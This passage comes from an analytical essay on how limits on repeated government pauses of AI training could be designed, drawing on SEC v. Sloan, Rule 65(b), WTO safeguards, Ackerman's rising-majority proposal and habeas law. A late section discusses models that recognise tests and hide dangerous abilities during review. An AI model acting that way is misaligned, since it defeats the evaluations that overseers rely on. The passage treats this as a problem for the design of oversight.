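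Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 of the shares and had also bet on the price falling, challenged the orders and argued the case himself. All nine justices agreed that the SEC had exceeded its authority. Six of them joined an opinion by Justice William Rehnquist, which held that a single set of circumstances can justify only one suspension of up to ten days, even if the SEC reviews every ten days whether another is needed.

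Rehnquist relied mainly on the wording of the statute. He also pointed out that other parts of the law let the SEC impose restrictions for up to 12 months, but only after notice and a chance to be heard. If the SEC could renew a ten-day order forever, it would hardly need those slower powers. He thought Congress meant the ten days to give the SEC time to prepare other remedies, such as seeking an injunction.

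The SEC wanted flexibility to renew its suspensions. According to the transcript of the argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Samuel H. Sloan* (1978), its lawyer, Harvey Pitt, said that it might take 180 days to build a case against a market manipulator. He accepted that 36 suspensions in a row might be an abuse of the SEC's discretion, but thought that no court could say so from the number alone. One justice asked whether staff could get a renewal by reporting that what they had said last week was still true. Pitt replied that the SEC required something new "at some point", but not necessarily every ten days.

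The SEC also argued that if it could suspend trading again on discovering a second fraud, it must be able to do so without a second fraud. Rehnquist answered that this didn't follow. He also wasn't persuaded that Congress had approved the practice, although a Senate committee had expressly accepted it in the 1960s. He said that if the SEC needed a longer suspension, it should ask Congress for one.

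The SEC also made an argument that an AI authority might easily copy. Pitt said the second series of orders had three separate grounds: the suspected manipulation, a change in the company's management, and the company's failure to file reports. Rehnquist doubted each of these would have justified a suspension by itself. He noted that even if they all did, 34 orders still had no new ground.

Three U.S. Supreme Court justices wrote or joined separate opinions that agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, criticized the SEC more harshly than the majority did. The SEC had once suspended trading in a security for 13 years, and its public notices gave only a standard phrase about protecting investors. When it agreed to give Sloan a hearing, it required him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong, without telling him what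 they were. Brennan feared that the ruling would have no force unless the SEC had to give reasons for each suspension, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the circumstances were new.

Harry Blackmun was more sympathetic to the SEC. He thought Congress had accepted some use of consecutive suspensions in an emergency, for instance when ten days was too short to warn the public about a suspected manipulation, but that 37 orders with almost no explanation went beyond this.

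The Court's rule would be harder to apply to AI, because a model changes as it trains. Suppose a test flags a model on day 20, the pause expires without a verdict, and the same test flags the model again on day 60. The suspicion is the same, but the model has trained further and may be more capable, so the second result is partly new evidence. To help judge how much is new, the authority could also test the saved day-20 version on day 60. If both versions gave the same result, the second flag would add little new evidence.

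Courts can also be slow to enforce a cap. In this case, the justices did not rule until two years after the last suspension had ended. They ruled anyway because the SEC might suspend trading in the shares again, and such short orders expired before any court could review them. A developer wrongly paused for an extra two weeks would have the same difficulty getting a court to review the pause in time.

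### Temporary restraining orders

American courts have a faster procedure for their own emergency orders. Under Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (United States Code, 2010), a judge can order someone to stop an activity without hearing their side if the applicant shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days (ten until December 2009). The judge can extend it for good cause "for a like period" but must record the reasons. Any longer extension needs the other side's consent, so the normal maximum without consent is 28 days.

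Courts don't grant extensions automatically. In *Sample Farms LLC et al v. ConocoPhillips Company* (2015), the plaintiffs asked for one the day before their order was due to expire, and the judge refused because they had not shown good cause.

The restrained party can ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows it. The court must hold a hearing with both sides as early as possible, and must dissolve the order if the applicant doesn't pursue the case there. If the applicant succeeds at the hearing, the court issues a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial. The 14-day limit is therefore mainly a deadline for giving the other side a chance to respond, since the court can stop the activity for longer than that.

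A limit of 14 days with one extension would have been long enough for the best-known AI cases of 2026. OpenAI took 25 days to decide that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and the US government lifted its remaining controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after 18 days. A ten-day cap with no renewal would have expired too early in both cases. OpenAI and the government set their own timetables, though, so a deadline might have made either of them work faster.

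In an AI regime, the consent rule could let an authority get around the cap just by asking, because a developer that depends on a government's goodwill may feel unable to refuse a longer pause. A court or an independent panel could check that the consent was voluntary, but it would struggle to detect unwritten pressure.

### The WTO's cooling-off rules

Trade law sets a minimum time between restrictions as well as limiting their length. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may protect a domestic industry from a damaging surge in imports with a temporary tariff or quota, called a safeguard. Under Article 7.5 of the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, when a safeguard ends, the country must wait as long as it lasted, or two years if that is longer, before imposing another on the same product.

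Article 7.6 sets looser limits on safeguards that last 180 days or less. A country can impose one again if at least a year has passed since the previous safeguard was introduced and it hasn't used such a measure on that product more than twice in the past five years. Because the year runs from the start of the earlier safeguard, the gap after a 180-day safeguard can be as short as 185 days. A witness before Canada's finance committee described the exception as a wait of only one year, according to openparliament.ca (2019), which overstates the gap.

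The five-year limit is also looser than it looks, because it seems to permit a third short safeguard within five years. Only safeguards before the new one count towards the limit, and two earlier ones are not "more than twice". In a pause regime, a developer and an authority could spend the whole pause arguing over wording like this.

The difference between the two articles gives governments a strong reason to keep safeguards short. A country that keeps one in place for 181 days must wait two years after it ends, instead of about six months. An AI regime could create the same incentive by setting a brief cooling-off period after a two-week pause and a much longer one after a three-month pause.

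Neither article makes an exception for new evidence, so a country has to wait even if a second surge of imports has a different cause. That may be tolerable in trade, where delay usually means lost sales and jobs, but it would be reckless to ignore an AI model's newly discovered ability to design biological weapons because an unrelated pause had ended a month earlier.

The WTO also lets countries act before an investigation is complete. Under Article 6, a country can impose a provisional safeguard for up to 200 days if there is clear preliminary evidence and waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair. The measure should be a tariff, which the country promptly refunds if the investigation doesn't confirm the problem. The time it is in force also counts towards the limits on the full safeguard. An AI authority could pay a developer compensation for a false alarm, since it couldn't give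 back the lost weeks, and could count the days of a provisional pause towards the maximum length of any later restriction.

### How Michigan's governor restarted an emergency

An authority can try to escape a cap by ending a pause and immediately declaring a new one. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, did this with her Covid emergency in 2020. A 1976 state law limited an emergency to 28 days unless the legislature extended it, much like the limit Pennsylvania's voters chose in 2021. Whitmer asked for a 70-day extension, but the legislature extended the emergency only to April 30. That day, she ended it and declared another one for the same reasons.

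Whitmer argued that she had to redeclare the emergency because the law said that the governor "shall" declare one whenever an emergency exists. All seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020). A blog post, *Michigan SCT Without Legislature's Assent Governor's Emergency Powers Terminate at 28 Days* (2020), quotes the central passage, which says a governor may declare an emergency once and can't redeclare "the same" one to avoid the legislature's limit.

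Whitmer had also relied on a 1945 emergency law that had no time limit. The court struck that law down by four votes to three because it gave the governor very broad powers for as long as she wanted, provided her orders were "reasonable" and "necessary". The three dissenters thought these standards were as precise as a law about unpredictable emergencies could be.

If the older law had survived, the cap in the newer one would have made little difference. Similarly, an AI authority might have to end a pause after 28 days, but another part of the same government could then stop the work under a different law, as the US government did with export controls in the case of Fable 5. A cap in an international agreement would therefore have to cover every halt a member government orders on the same evidence, whichever agency orders it.

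The ruling came 155 days after Whitmer restarted the emergency. The court refused to push its effective date back to October 30, according to ICLE's *Navigate Your Practice Through COVID-19*. That was faster than in the Sloan case, but by then a 14-day AI pause could have been restarted ten times. A cap needs a judge or panel that can rule within days, and an international authority might have no court above it unless the treaty created one.

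### One training run under three rules

Suppose a developer plans a 200-day training run, and alarms sound 20, 60 and 150 days after it starts. Each confirmation review takes 30 days. With no limits, the authority would halt training throughout each review, delaying the run by 90 days in total. The table compares this delay with the delays under the rules from the Sloan case, Rule 65(b) and Article 7.6. It assumes the authority can't get a second restraining order on the same grounds, which the text of Rule 65(b) doesn't settle.

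| Rule | Days halted if the alarms concern three different dangers | Days halted if all three concern the same suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90 | 90 |
| Sloan: ten days for each set of circumstances | 30 | 10 |
| Rule 65(b): 14 days and one equal extension | 84 | 28 |
| WTO: at least a year between the starts of short pauses | 30 | 30 |

When three alarms each concern a different danger, the Sloan and WTO rules both halt training for 30 days in total, but divide those days differently among the reviews. The Sloan rule halts training for the first ten days of each review. The WTO rule halts it for the whole first review and none of the later ones, because the authority can't order another pause until day 385, long after the run has ended. If early alarms tend to be weak and later models more dangerous, the only pause under the WTO rule comes at the alarm that matters least.

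A year is too long for AI, so an authority might choose a cooling-off period of 60 days. It would still have to decide when that period starts. If the 60 days run from the start of the last pause, as under Article 7.6, the authority can't act on the second alarm until day 80, when ten days of the second review remain. It can then pause training for the full period after the third alarm, so training stops for 70 days in total. If the 60 days run from the end of the last pause, the authority can't act until day 110. The second review is over by then, so training never stops for the second alarm, and the total falls to 60 days.

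The Rule 65(b) version comes closest to matching the length of the reviews. If the suspected dangers are different, the model trains during only the last two days of each review. If the suspicion is the same each time, the rule cuts the total pause by more than two-thirds, which is what someone worried about serial pauses would want. Its weakness is that the total depends so heavily on whether the grounds are new. At $10 million a day, the difference between 84 days and 28 is $560 million, so both sides would have good reason to fight over whether they are.

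Faster reviews would help more than any of these limits. If each review took ten days instead of 30, training would stop for only 30 days in total, even without a cap, and no suspect model would train while under review. The Sloan cap with 30-day reviews also stops training for 30 days, but it lets the model train during 60 days of review. Spending on more testers may therefore help developers more than a stricter cap, as long as faster reviews are just as accurate.

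### When the developer knows it can't be stopped

With any fixed limit, the developer knows exactly when the authority can't act on a suspicion. Once the allowed pauses have run out, the developer can schedule its riskiest work for that time without hiding anything or breaking any rule.

Even a short period of immunity could cover a large change in AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and by September 1, 12 weeks later, OpenAI had judged Astra to be at the Critical level and ready for release. If the authority had paused one of these companies in early June under a one-year rule, it could not have stopped that company's next model, and perhaps not the one after it. Finke cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson, a researcher at Epoch AI, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A year without pauses is longer than that lead, so a Chinese developer that had just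 been paused could pass today's best American models before anyone could pause it again.

The earlier test gives a rough idea of the risk. In every 1,000 uses, it correctly flags a dangerous model 18 times. If an authority tests a new model from the same developer each month, the chance of correctly flagging at least one dangerous model is about 3.6% during a 60-day cooling-off period and almost 20% during a year. These figures assume that the developer doesn't plan around the rule. The risk would be higher if the developer saved its most dangerous experiments for the cooling-off period.

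An absolute cooling-off period also has the same main drawback as a cap on the number of pauses. It blocks pauses even when the evidence is strong, whereas a higher evidence threshold would still allow them.

### Exceptions that keep the authority able to act

Supporters of limits can answer much of this by making an exception for new evidence. The Sloan ruling gives some support for such an exception, because the justices objected to repeated suspensions for one scheme, not to a second suspension for a different scheme. They left open whether the SEC could order that second suspension immediately after the first. With this exception, the limit would protect a developer only from repeated pauses over the same suspicion, and the developer could never be sure that its next experiment wouldn't raise a new one.

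The authority could call all its evidence new. Rehnquist's treatment of the SEC's three grounds suggests asking whether the new evidence would have justified a pause if the earlier pause had never happened. This test would stop most relabelling of old evidence, but it is too strict when two weak pieces of evidence support each other. Suppose a model starts with a 2% chance of being dangerous. One result triples the odds of danger, raising the chance to 5.8%, and leads to a pause that expires without a verdict. An independent result then doubles the odds. By itself, the second result would have raised the chance to only 3.9%, below the 5% threshold, but the two together raise it to 10.9%. The authority should be able to act on the combined evidence.

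A fairer test would be whether the new evidence substantially changes the overall estimate, and the authority would have to publish its reasoning, as Brennan wanted. Governments would still argue about it. Finke notes that treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a member withdraw because of "extraordinary events", and that members have disagreed over whether a withdrawal was legitimate. The United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal. Letting each government interpret the exception for itself could cause similar disputes over pauses, so an independent panel should probably decide what counts as new evidence.

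A cap on provisional pauses also needn't limit what happens once reviewers confirm the danger. The SEC could still go to court after a ten-day suspension ended, and it sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin while the first series of suspensions was running. A court that issues a temporary restraining order can replace it with an injunction. An AI authority that confirmed a danger on day 27 could keep the work stopped while the danger lasted. A cooling-off period wouldn't prevent it from acting on proof that arrived later.

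This doesn't help when the review is unfinished, as in Pitt's example of the 180-day investigation. The authority then has neither proof of danger nor a good reason to believe the model is safe. A middle stage would help. After the first 28 days, the authority could keep some restrictions in place if it persuaded a panel, with the developer present, that danger was reasonably likely. These restrictions might limit the model's internet access or the number of staff who could use it, so the developer could continue some work during the investigation.

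Rehnquist suggested that when the ten days ran out, the SEC could take the milder step of publishing what it knew and letting investors decide for themselves. An AI authority could similarly tell governments, business customers and cloud providers about an unresolved suspicion, and they might refuse to use the model or demand more tests. But people outside the company can't protect themselves from a model that is still being trained inside it, and the details of a suspected weapons capability may be too dangerous to publish.

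The authority should also keep monitoring between pauses. Under a cap on halts, inspectors could still read logs, test new versions of the model and finish the review. If the developer scheduled dangerous work for the cooling-off period, inspectors would be watching, and they are the people most likely to find new evidence. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, 20% extra by OpenAI's estimate, but developers would lose less from it than from a halt.

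If a model can do serious harm faster than a panel can meet, monitoring alone is not enough during a cooling-off period. The Hugging Face attack shows why inspectors would also need permission to stop a particular activity for a few hours. These stops shouldn't count against the developer's allowance of pauses, but their total length would need its own limit, perhaps 24 hours a month. Otherwise an authority that had run out of pauses could order six-hour stops one after another, as the SEC did with its ten-day orders.

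## Requiring stronger evidence for each further pause

Requiring stronger evidence for each further pause makes each one harder to obtain than the last, but it never rules out another pause and so avoids the main drawback of fixed limits.

The requirement can take several forms. A new-evidence rule requires evidence the authority didn't have when it ordered the previous pause, much as *SEC v. Sloan* allowed one suspension for each "single set of circumstances". A stronger-evidence rule requires a higher probability of danger or a more reliable kind of proof. A larger-majority rule requires more votes and leaves the voters to judge the evidence.

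These rules can give different answers in the same case. If the test that flagged a model flags it again a week later, the second result is new, but it proves little because the test may have made the same mistake twice. A frightened council might renew the pause by a large majority without any new result.

### When a review finds nothing

An authority needs to renew a pause only if the confirmation review has not yet confirmed the danger. If the reviewers had a fair chance to find it, their failure to do so is evidence that the model is harmless. The case for renewal is therefore weaker than the case for the original pause, even without alarm fatigue.

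Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, and d the chance that a review would confirm a real danger. A dangerous model gets through the review with probability 1 − d. A harmless one always gets through, assuming that reviewers never confirm a danger that isn't there. By Bayes' rule, a review that finds nothing changes the chance of danger from p to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With the 15.5% chance from the earlier example and two made-up values for d, the results are:

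| Chance that a review confirms a real danger | After the first flag | After one empty review | After two empty reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15.5% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 15.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% |

With the good review, the authority could narrowly justify one renewal under the 5% threshold, but not a second. With the poor review, it could justify five renewals before the chance of danger fell below 5%.

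The threshold for pausing hasn't changed, and an authority would need a special rule only if it kept citing the original 15.5% instead of honestly updating its estimate. After a review that finds nothing, new evidence has to multiply the odds of danger by 1/(1 − d) to bring the chance back up to 15.5%. That factor is about 3.3 for the good review and 1.25 for the poor one, so a renewal should require stronger new evidence after a better review.

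Reviewers can easily overestimate how good they are. Finke describes a 2025 experiment in which Zou and colleagues had testers spend 3,000 hours in total trying to get harmful output from an AI system. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. An authority could estimate d by planting a dangerous ability in some models and counting how often reviewers found it.

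This calculation applies only when a pause is renewed over the same suspicion. A review that finds no dangerous hacking ability in a model provides almost no evidence about whether the model can design a virus. The loss of trust also does not justify requiring more evidence for each unrelated pause, since that loss does the most harm at the start. The evidence required should therefore rise with each renewal and return to the starting level for a different danger.

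### Ackerman's rising majorities

The best-developed proposal for rising majorities concerns terrorism. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, argues that a government should be able to declare an emergency alone for only a week, or two if the legislature isn't sitting. After that, the emergency would lapse unless enough legislators voted to continue it:

| Period | Support needed |
|---|---|
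| First two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he was not committed to these particular details. He wanted each vote to force a public debate about whether the emergency was still necessary, and he expected that 80% support could not be sustained for long unless terrorists kept striking. A government that would soon need the opposition's votes would also have reason to use its powers mildly, and would find it harder to present itself as the country's only saviour at an election.

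The rising thresholds also help legislators who have doubts but fear looking weak. They can support the emergency twice, then oppose extending it again. At the last step, the emergency would end even if 79 legislators voted to extend it and only 21 voted against.

Ackerman preferred this to a hard cap like Poland's. The Polish constitution allows a state of emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60, after which it must end even if the crisis continues. Ackerman thought officials in that position would be tempted to break the law. An AI authority that had used all its pauses but still had a serious suspicion would face the same temptation.

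But Ackerman would not have allowed anything like a provisional pause. He would permit an emergency only after an attack, because security services always describe threats as serious and keep the evidence secret. He saw no point in making a prime minister prove to judges that the alarm was justified this time, since the situation would have changed before they ruled. This objection is weaker for AI when outsiders can repeat a test on a saved copy of the model, but it applies in full when a government keeps its evidence secret, as in the first days of the Fable 5 order.

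Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubted that the votes would mean much. They expected some series of declarations to look in hindsight like repeated false alarms, after which the public would see each new one as an empty political exercise. They also thought that preventing terrorism required permanent, narrow powers rather than broad powers for a few months.

Ackerman replied in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that the votes would never be a formality, because innocent detainees would come home angry and legislators would have to face them before voting again. An AI pause would put much less pressure on the members of an international council voting on it, because it would anger one company and its customers, and most members would never have to face either. Tribe and Gudridge's preference for narrow, constant powers also suits AI well, since inspectors can monitor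 a model continuously without halting it.

Another critic, David Cole, objected that different emergency powers might need different time limits. Ackerman insisted on one vote for the whole package, because separate votes would make it harder for the public to see who was responsible for what. For AI, Cole's objection seems stronger. If cutting a model off from the internet costs a tenth as much as a full pause and averts half the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. After two reviews that each had a 70% chance of detecting a real danger and found nothing, the chance is 1.6%, so the authority should let training resume but keep the model offline, which a single vote on both measures would not allow.

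Ackerman also saw that his system would give governments more reason to hide embarrassing facts, since they would need opposition votes. He proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. An AI authority that needed a larger majority for each further pause would be tempted to hide reviews that had found nothing, so council members should see every result before they vote.

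### South Africa's two steps

South Africa adopted a simpler version before Ackerman wrote his essay. Under section 37 of its constitution, reproduced in Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs 60%. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

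Ackerman praised the rule but thought the required majority stopped rising too soon. The African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in the 1999 election, 26 more than it needed to reach 60%, so it could have extended an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes. A further step at 70% would have required 280 votes, at least 14 of them from other parties.

The South African rule partly addresses this, because the courts can decide whether an extension is valid even if the governing party has enough votes to pass it. Requiring a larger majority would make the power harder to abuse in the first place, but it would also let a smaller minority end an emergency that was still necessary.

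Section 37 has a separate rule for people detained during an emergency. If a court releases someone, the state can't detain that person again on the same grounds unless it first shows a court good cause. An AI regime could copy this rule. The authority could order a first pause by itself, but if a panel ended that pause, the authority would have to persuade the panel before stopping the same work again over the same suspicion.

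### Second habeas corpus petitions

American law has a much stricter rule for prisoners who repeatedly challenge their detention. A prisoner can file a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a court to rule that the detention is unlawful. According to an official note in the U.S. Code's *Finality of determination* (2023), 119 people had filed 597 of these petitions in one court by the mid-1940s, and one of them had filed 50 in less than five years.

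Before 1996, a federal court could refuse to hear a state prisoner's later petition unless it raised a new ground that the prisoner hadn't deliberately held back. Congress tightened the rule that year, and a court must now dismiss any claim the prisoner has already made. A claim based on new facts can go ahead only if the prisoner couldn't have discovered them earlier through reasonable effort. The facts must also show, by clear and convincing evidence, that no reasonable factfinder would have convicted the prisoner without the constitutional error. A separate exception covers certain new rules of constitutional law.

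So Congress went from requiring something new to requiring something both new and very strong. Under the law, a panel of three appeal judges has 30 days to decide whether a petition appears to meet the standard. If it does, a trial court examines it fully. An AI regime could use a similar quick check to reject weak requests to renew a pause before they took up much time.

But judges don't always keep to the deadline. Troy Davis, a prisoner on death row in Georgia, applied for permission to file a second petition on October 22, 2008. The Eleventh Circuit issued its decision, *In re Troy Anthony Davis* (2009), 176 days later, on April 16. If a panel took that long to decide on an AI pause, most of a 200-day training run could be over before it ruled.

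The main argument for the strict rule is finality. The Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Brief for Petitioner* (2026) argues that every further petition intrudes on the authority of state courts, and that Congress has already decided how to balance finality against the need to correct errors.

The case behind the brief also shows what a strict rule can exclude. Dexter Johnson, who was sentenced to death for murder, claims to have an intellectual disability, which would bar his execution under a 2002 Supreme Court ruling. His claim relies on a diagnosis made under a newer psychiatric manual. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead. Texas asked the Supreme Court to reverse that decision, arguing that the legal rule predated Johnson's crime and that the new diagnosis had no bearing on his guilt.

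On this reading, the law would exclude relevant new evidence because that evidence bears on a different question from the one Congress specified. An AI rule could have a similar flaw if it counted evidence as new only when the model had changed. If testers develop a better test and run it on an old saved model, the result should count as new evidence even though the model is the same.

The habeas rule can also keep an innocent person in prison by excluding strong evidence that the prisoner should have found sooner. Supporters can reply that without such a limit, no conviction would ever be final. Finality matters much less for an AI model that is still in training. An AI authority should be able to use strong evidence that it carelessly overlooked, just as it should be able to use strong evidence that an accuser held back.

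### A possible evidence ladder for AI

The ladder below is an illustration, and its probabilities come from the same made-up test as before:

| Halt | Evidence required | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| First pause, up to 14 days | One test flags the model | 15.5% |
| One renewal, up to 14 more days | A second team flags the same saved version with a different test | About 62% |
| Any longer halt | Reviewers see the model carry out the dangerous task in a sealed environment | About 99% |

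The 62% is the earlier figure for a flag that a second, independent test confirms. The last step assumes that reviewers could get 60% of dangerous models to carry out the task, and would wrongly conclude that only 1% of harmless models can do it.

The second team should use a different test. If it reused the first one, and half of the false flags came from a flaw that produced the same wrong answer every time, a second flag would raise the chance of danger from 15.5% to only about 23%. The model would probably still be harmless, even though the result had been replicated.

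The ladder is much stricter than the cost-loss rule. If a poor review finds nothing, the chance of danger is still 12.8% and renewing the pause would have an expected net benefit of 7.8 units, but the ladder would end the pause. That would be right if each renewal destroyed as much trust as a new false alarm and that trust was worth 10 units, because the threshold for renewal would then rise to 13.6%. If people instead saw a renewal as part of the same false alarm and lost little more trust, ending the pause would be a mistake.

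A less strict ladder would let the authority renew a pause whenever its updated estimate was above the threshold and a panel agreed with the estimate. This would block fewer useful pauses, but the panel would have to judge figures that experts may disagree about, which is harder than verifying that a result has been replicated.

### Slowing the review

If stronger evidence is required by a fixed date to extend a pause, a developer can escape the extension by delaying the reviewers. It might argue for days about trade secrets or hand over the wrong version of the model. On day 14, when the stronger evidence is due, the authority would still have only the warning that triggered the pause, and the pause would end.

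If a pause costs $10 million a day, a developer with a harmless model would usually want a quick review. A developer that expected reviewers to find a danger would have more to gain from stalling, because losing 14 days would cost it $140 million, while a confirmed danger that took 100 days to fix would cost $1 billion.

Reviewers who can't examine a model have no chance of confirming a danger, so d in the updating formula is zero and the chance of danger stays at 15.5%. Therefore, only days when they have adequate access should count towards the 14. The original evidence would then support the pause for as long as the developer kept the reviewers out.

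A refusal can also be evidence of danger. If developers with dangerous models were twice as likely to refuse access as those with harmless ones, a refusal would raise the chance of danger from 15.5% to about 27%. But developers with harmless models also have secrets to protect, and an authority could provoke a refusal by making unreasonable demands. Before stopping the clock, a panel would need to decide what access the reviewers really needed.

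### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is under review might hide a dangerous ability, and repeating the review wouldn't help. Suppose half of all dangerous models could hide the ability in every review, and each review had a 70% chance of catching any other dangerous model. Even an unlimited number of reviews that found nothing would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 15.5% to 8.4%.

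The ladder would release such a model after 14 days because nobody had replicated the result. The cost-loss rule would keep it paused forever, because 8.4% is above the threshold. To avoid both outcomes, reviewers need a method that the model can't recognise or can't fool. Alaga and Schuett suggest that investigators could study a model's inner workings as well as its behaviour during a pause. Reviewers could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work.

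If most advanced models could recognise tests, a lower evidence requirement for models that do so would cover nearly all of them. An authority could then explain every review that found nothing as successful deception, and the requirement for stronger evidence at each further pause would no longer restrain the authority.

False evidence can also prolong a pause. Finke warns that if an agreement could end only when AI stopped causing harm, someone who wanted to keep it in force might cause an incident on purpose. Under an evidence ladder, a rival might use carefully chosen prompts to make a model behave dangerously and present this as confirmation. The reviewers should therefore have to reproduce the behaviour themselves, under conditions like those in which people would use the model.

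### Votes and alliances

Rising majorities are even easier to defeat if countries vote with their allies. In a council of 20 members, a simple majority is 11 votes, so ten members can block a renewal by voting against it or abstaining. At 60% it takes nine, at 70% seven, and at 80% only five. A powerful country with four loyal allies could therefore block any renewal that needed 80%, whatever the evidence against its company, while a country with no allies would lack that protection.

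Ackerman designed his steps for legislators who might change their minds as the public's fear faded. Governments in an international council may care more about trade or defence agreements than about the latest test results. Lobbyists may also target the decision to extend an agreement, as Finke notes, and a vote every two weeks would give them many opportunities.

Votes are still useful for questions that tests can't answer, such as how much economic loss is acceptable to avoid a small chance of disaster. The council could set the steps before anyone knew which company they would affect, and technical reviewers could then decide whether the evidence had reached the next step. Governments would still argue about who appointed the reviewers, but they couldn't block a particular pause just by voting together.

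### Resetting the ladder

A model may become more capable after a pause ends, and an earlier review that found nothing is then weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose 4% of models at the new level are dangerous, instead of 2%. A single flag now means a 27% chance of danger, up from 15.5%. If one flag was enough to pause the weaker version, it would make little sense to require a second test before pausing this one.

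However, training is supposed to make a model more capable, so resetting the ladder after every improvement would effectively remove it. Before training began, the authority and the developer could agree on a level of general ability that would trigger a reset. The authority could also reset the ladder if a test flagged the new version but not the one saved at the last review, because that would suggest the danger had appeared since then.

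Under Ackerman's proposal, after an emergency ends, the majority needed for a new one would fall by one step every two months, from 80% to 70%, then to 60%, then to a simple majority. In an AI regime, this would account for changes that nobody had measured, and unlike a cooling-off period, it would never rule out a pause. But two months per step is slow for AI. In the 12 weeks between the release of Fable 5 and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level, a requirement of 80% would have fallen only to 70%.
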